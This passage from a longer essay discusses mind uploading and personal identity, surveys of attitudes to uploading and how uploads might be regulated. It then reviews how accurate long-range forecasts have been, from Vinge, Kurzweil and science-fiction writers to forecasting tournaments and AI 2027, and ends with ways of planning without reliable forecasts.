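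But forgetting would separate her from her earlier self just as growth would. Suppose each century she kept 90 percent of the memories and traits she had at its start. That may be less change than most people go through between the ages of ten and seventy. After a thousand years she would have 35 percent of the original, and after five thousand about half a percent. Chalmers's reasoning about small steps implies that she is the same person throughout. On Parfit's view, hardly anything that mattered in her survival would be left. She would never have died, though, and people who fear death mainly as an event might find that enough.

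In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 45 percent said they would choose immortality and 41 percent said they would not.

### What people believe

The same survey included a question about what happens to someone when a digital emulation replaces her brain. Of the 1,017 philosophers who answered, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies, and 27 percent the view that she survives. More thought a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys her and rebuilds her from new matter, with 35 percent accepting or leaning towards survival and 40 percent towards death.

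These figures are a little surprising, because the psychological view of identity was easily the most popular, at 44 percent, against 19 percent for the biological view. In the 2009 survey, 67 percent of those who held the psychological view thought a person would survive the teletransporter. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain part of the gap. In 2020 only 39 percent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 67 percent thought Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese.

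Psychologists have mostly asked the public whether uploading is right or wrong. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 people in total. Participants who knew more science fiction or were anxious about death approved of uploading more. Those who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. Michael Laakasuo told PsyPost (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, 2021) that his team kept finding the link with sexual disgust and had no idea why.

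For *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) surveyed another 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval of mind uploading averaged 4.58 among those who believed nothing follows death, 4.21 among the uncertain, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the universe also approved less, though this explained under 4 percent of the variation.

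In the story that participants read, tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Because he survives in the story, the scores measure what people think of a successful upload, not whether they expect uploading to succeed. In the 2018 studies, the results held whether or not the scientist's body died, a detail that matters in several theories of identity.

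Research suggests that ordinary people are less demanding than philosophers about what counts as survival. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that varying the details of the thought experiments made no difference to people's judgements, apparently because they think survival requires very little. Enthusiasts are even less demanding. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, whose respondents were mostly not typical members of the public, 43 percent said they cared as much about an upload of themselves in 200 years, made by a scan that destroyed the brain, as about themselves today.

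A majority in any of these groups could easily be wrong, because nobody has observed what they are judging. Philosophers know the arguments better than other people, but the arguments conflict. Experience with uploads would help less than one might expect. People who thought uploading was death would refuse it, while those who went ahead would wake up, or seem to, and report that they were fine. Chalmers expects gradual uploading to persuade nearly everyone and the doubters to look faintly ridiculous. He may well be right, but public opinion would move the same way even if every upload were a different person from the original or felt nothing.

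### Acting without an answer

Governments might therefore have to regulate uploading without knowing what it does to people. They could start by banning companies from advertising it as survival. Jeffrey Brown, another of the MIT researchers, told the McGovern Institute that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or their independence to a digital model that isn't really them.

A legislature could treat a destructive scan like assisted dying, with the same checks on consent and perhaps the same limits on who may ask for it. How much a person risks depends on how long she would otherwise live. A patient with a month to live who thinks she has a one in four chance of surviving as an upload risks that month, while a healthy woman of thirty with the same odds risks about fifty years. Someone who only has her brain preserved can leave the choice between revival and uploading to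 people who may know more, although she must trust them to choose well.

The law would also have to protect uploads that might be conscious. If a government wrongly assumed that they felt nothing, it could permit the torture of millions of people. A ban on cruelty would do little harm by comparison, even if the uploads turned out not to be conscious. Handing the world over to them would be much riskier, because there might then be nobody left to experience it. Bostrom has used the phrase "Disneyland without children" to describe a future full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

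Ownership is easier, because a contract can settle it without deciding whether the upload is the same person. Before her scan, the lawyer could sign an agreement on who keeps the house, the savings and the debts. Voting needs a public rule, because otherwise anyone able to copy themselves could gain a thousand votes by making a thousand copies the night before an election.

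## How well people have predicted the distant future

Popper, Vinge and their critics argued mostly about whether prediction is possible in principle. People have also made thousands of forecasts with specific dates, many of which have passed. In his 1993 paper, Vinge claimed that nobody could see past the singularity, but he also made several forecasts about the approach to it.

### Vinge's own score

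| Vinge's claim in 1993 | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and the human era will end shortly afterwards. | The thirty years ran out in March 2023. People still run the world. | Failed |
| It would be surprising if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. | It did not come before 2005. AI now beats nearly everyone at some tasks but not at all of them. | Open |
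| Automation will replace higher and higher jobs. | AI does long pieces of programming and proves theorems. | True |
| True technological unemployment will finally arrive. | American unemployment is 4.0 percent. In 1993 it was about 6.9 percent. | Failed so far |
| People vastly underestimate the Internet's power and influence. | Billions of people depend on it. | True |
| The Internet may bring about the singularity before anything else does. | AI laboratories have come closer than any network of users. | Failed so far |
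| Critics of machine intelligence will have "good press" for a while. | They had it for about two decades. | True |

The first claim is worded loosely enough that a defender could say researchers already had the means in 2023 and only needed more time and computers. The Internet also contributed in a way Vinge did not mention, by supplying text for training language models.

His reason for expecting critics to do well has held up too. He thought machines would disappoint people until hardware matched the human brain, and probably for some time after that, because developing the software would involve many false starts. On the lowest estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a supercomputer reached that level in 2008, fourteen years before chatbots impressed the general public.

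Vinge proposed human-computer chess teams, hoping they would do for intelligence amplification what computer tournaments had done for AI. This was a proposal, not a prediction, so it can't be counted as right or wrong. Organisers held such events, but the human partners eventually had little to add. Vinge also asked for interfaces that didn't tie people to a desk, which worked out much better, although he noted that companies were already putting a lot of effort into them.

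Vinge was good at identifying trends that would continue, but he expected some of their effects too soon. His main forecast could still come true, but one correct forecast would be weak evidence of skill, because many people have named dates for thinking machines. Vinge gave exact years partly because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years.

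### Kurzweil's four report cards

Luck matters less in a longer list of forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same material into 172 statements and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of a 2020 assessment in which another 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

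| Grader | Year predicted | True or nearly true (%) | Partly true or undecided (%) | False or nearly false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| Armstrong's nine direct volunteers | 2009 | 42 | 12 | 46 |
| Armstrong's second group | 2009 | 30 | 13 | 57 |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24 | 10 | 67 |

Much of the gap comes from how generously graders read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted cameras as portable computers, which helped him claim that most portable computers had no keyboard. He treated forecasts that were a few years late as essentially correct, arguing that he had been describing decades. Other futurists who mark their own work get similar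 results. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one rates 66 percent of his forecasts correct and another 22 percent essentially correct.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single forecast would have given him zero.

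Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the predictions for 2019, all of which they rated false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality, including a fully convincing simulation of touch. He had also expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely. Both forecasts were wrong in 2019 but seemed to come true in 2020, when a pandemic closed schools and offices. A simple count of correct forecasts includes those that came true for reasons the forecaster never considered.

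### Three novelists and a list of futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they haven't been chosen for their successful predictions. He asked a group called Arb Research to examine the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all of them for at least thirty years ahead. When a writer gave no date, Arb generally used his average time span. It put ambiguous forecasts in a separate category and rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend).

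Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including many that were far from obvious. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition, and that telephone screens would also show documents and passages from books. He wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke was right about as often, but fewer of his correct predictions were surprising. Heinlein was right about 35 percent of the time, and many of his correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel. He predicted both that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that we would have conquered it.

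Even a forecast that looks clear can be hard to grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb's grader called this wrong, apparently because he took it to mean travel for large numbers of people. One reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years after the forecast, but then found the passage in his own copy of the book. Heinlein was discussing hospitals for old people on the Moon, and the reader decided that the grader had a point.

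Dan Luu, a programmer, was much less impressed by the futurists he sampled from Wikipedia's list. He gave Kurzweil 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and found several others too vague to score. Linch's *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) presents Luu's work as an answer to Karnofsky and Arb. For comparison, Luu added some people whose forecasts he remembered as good, though he warned that choosing them from memory could bias the result. These forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, whereas the poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. Bryan Caplan, the economist who attacked Hanson's book, scored 100 percent, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims.

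Luu and Arb graded different people by different standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Karnofsky thinks forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's, which took little effort.

### Putting numbers on it

Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and was disappointed. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he explains that most old forecasters didn't say how confident they were, had little incentive to be accurate, and often made predictions too vague to check. One 1964 forecast, for example, was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

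Some of the precise forecasts Muehlhauser found did well. One from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.2 billion. One from 1972 predicted that the air in 2000 would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it contained about 370. But these quantities change slowly, and extending past trends in a straight line might have worked as well. He complains that there is usually no such simple method to compare a forecaster with.

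*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 states or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and also whether 40 borders or states would change through war, negotiation or secession. He could score the last answers in 2022.

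The researchers scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, while someone who always gave a zero chance would have scored about 0.08. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, while always giving a zero chance would have scored about 0.15. Forecasts got worse over longer periods, and the errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

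People can sometimes predict 25 years ahead, and whether expertise helps depends on the subject. It probably helped with nuclear weapons because a state needs years of visible work to build them. But the evidence is thin, because only three countries changed nuclear status and only four of the people questioned in 1988 were experts. The scores also depend on how history happened to turn out. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the answers as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it vanished when they assumed a nuclear war had occurred.

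### Forecasting tournaments and AI

A tournament on threats to humanity, held between June and October 2022, tested how well people can predict AI. Some of the 169 participants were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

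The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters were further off. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists at 8.6 percent.

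Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. This works well for elections and wars, but it may have led them to underestimate a technology that was speeding up. Kurzweil mostly made the opposite error, expecting hardware and virtual reality to arrive too soon. No simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would therefore have improved both sets of forecasts.

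Even careful institutes have trouble wording forecasts. LEAP, an expert panel, asked its members to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress up to 2030. On average, they expected 23 percent of members to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent probability, then changed the text after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The readers were right, because a panel certain that exactly 23 percent would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one that saw a 23 percent chance of everyone choosing it. Another question was much easier to settle. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question in November 2026.

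AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the next year or two will show whether they level off there or become much better. If they level off, the world itself probably limits how well anyone can predict, as Popper would have expected, but if they keep improving, more intelligent minds can predict more of the future than our own record suggests.

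### How AI 2027 has held up

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month. Its central idea, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, is that automating AI research leads to a surge in what AI can do. In the story, AI programmers surpass the best human ones in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Some of the five thought at the time the real events would probably take longer.

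They graded the first part themselves in early 2026. Most of their descriptions of 2025 had held up, but measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. For example, they had expected a score of 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best models reached about 75 percent. At that pace, an event the story places two years after publication would come about three years after it.

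Since then the gap may have narrowed. In the story, AI roughly doubles the company's research speed by late 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic this autumn was also a doubling, though with a wide margin of error and only for well-defined tasks. The story also depicts a turbulent job market for junior programmers, which fits the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.

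Progress so far has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted, but the scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts from 2022. Its boldest claims all concern 2027. Nearly everything that has happened is also consistent with steady, rapid progress without any runaway.

### The breaks that people have already lived through

These records don't show whether anyone can predict what follows a singularity. Human forecasters were predicting the results of human actions, and Tetlock chose questions about things that would change slowly. A good record in ordinary times can even be misleading. Caplan's way of winning bets would look excellent until the year a break came. If the chance of a break is 3 percent every year, someone who predicts "no break" each January will be right about 97 percent of the time, yet the chance of at least one break in 25 years is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53 percent.

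A few historical events come closer, though none is very close. Farming began thousands of years before writing, so there are no forecasts to check. It also spread so slowly that few people could have noticed an abrupt change within their lifetimes.

Some predictions survive in writing from the start of the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work. Smith understood well how dividing up labour raises output, but he thought a country would eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed and then stop growing. He reasoned carefully from the economy he knew and did not foresee the lasting growth that industry would bring. The Marquis de Condorcet did better in 1794, though he did not know what would drive the changes he predicted. Writing in hiding from the French revolutionary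 government, he foresaw longer lives, more food from the same land, equal rights for women and the end of slavery, but he also expected nations to give up war.

Contact between unequal societies is the closest parallel, because one side meets abilities that it did not develop. In 1519 the rulers of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs. They expected to defeat their old enemy and did so within two years, but they did not foresee the smallpox that arrived in 1520 or three centuries of Spanish rule. Japanese officials had more warning, because they had read about Britain's defeat of China in 1842. After American warships appeared in 1853, they began acquiring Western weapons and methods, and Japan stayed independent.

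These cases suggest that people can predict who will win the next contest better than they can predict what sort of society will follow. They also suggest that having an earlier example helps a great deal, but nobody has an example of a civilisation that met superintelligence. Cortés also soon found interpreters, whereas Vinge's claim is about minds whose ideas no interpreter could explain to us.

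### Choosing without a forecast

People who distrust every forecast still have to make decisions. They can write several different scenarios and prepare for each. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell described futures in which exporting countries sharply raised the price of oil. When that happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about their response.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed using computers to generate a very large number of possible futures and looking for policies that do reasonably well in most of them.

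An invented case shows how this can work. A government has $100 billion to spend on protecting workers. If human jobs last for decades, retraining will bring $150 billion in benefits and a public fund of shares will bring $110 billion. If machines take most jobs within ten years, retraining will bring $20 billion and the fund $200 billion. The fund is at most $40 billion worse than retraining, but retraining can be $180 billion worse than the fund. On average, the fund does better if the chance of rapid job losses is above about 18 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 30 percent and 90 percent can therefore agree on the fund without settling their disagreement.

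The method protects people only against futures that somebody has listed. The fund may be worth nothing if whoever controls the machines can seize it. Planners can look for such failures, but they can't know that they have found them all.

That is a reason to prefer steps that people can undo. A legislature unsure about uploads could license them for five years instead of permanently, and would know more when the licence ran out. But waiting has drawbacks, and it can also remove options. Workers who want a share in the machines, for example, have to act early to keep that option open.

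Planners can also decide in advance which events would change their minds. Vinge did this in 1993, when he wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of more complex machines. Processor speeds did stall around then, mainly because the chips ran too hot, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

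Such signs help only if there is time to act on them. Few governments could agree on anything during a takeoff that lasted less than 100 hours, so governments would have to adopt any measures for it beforehand.
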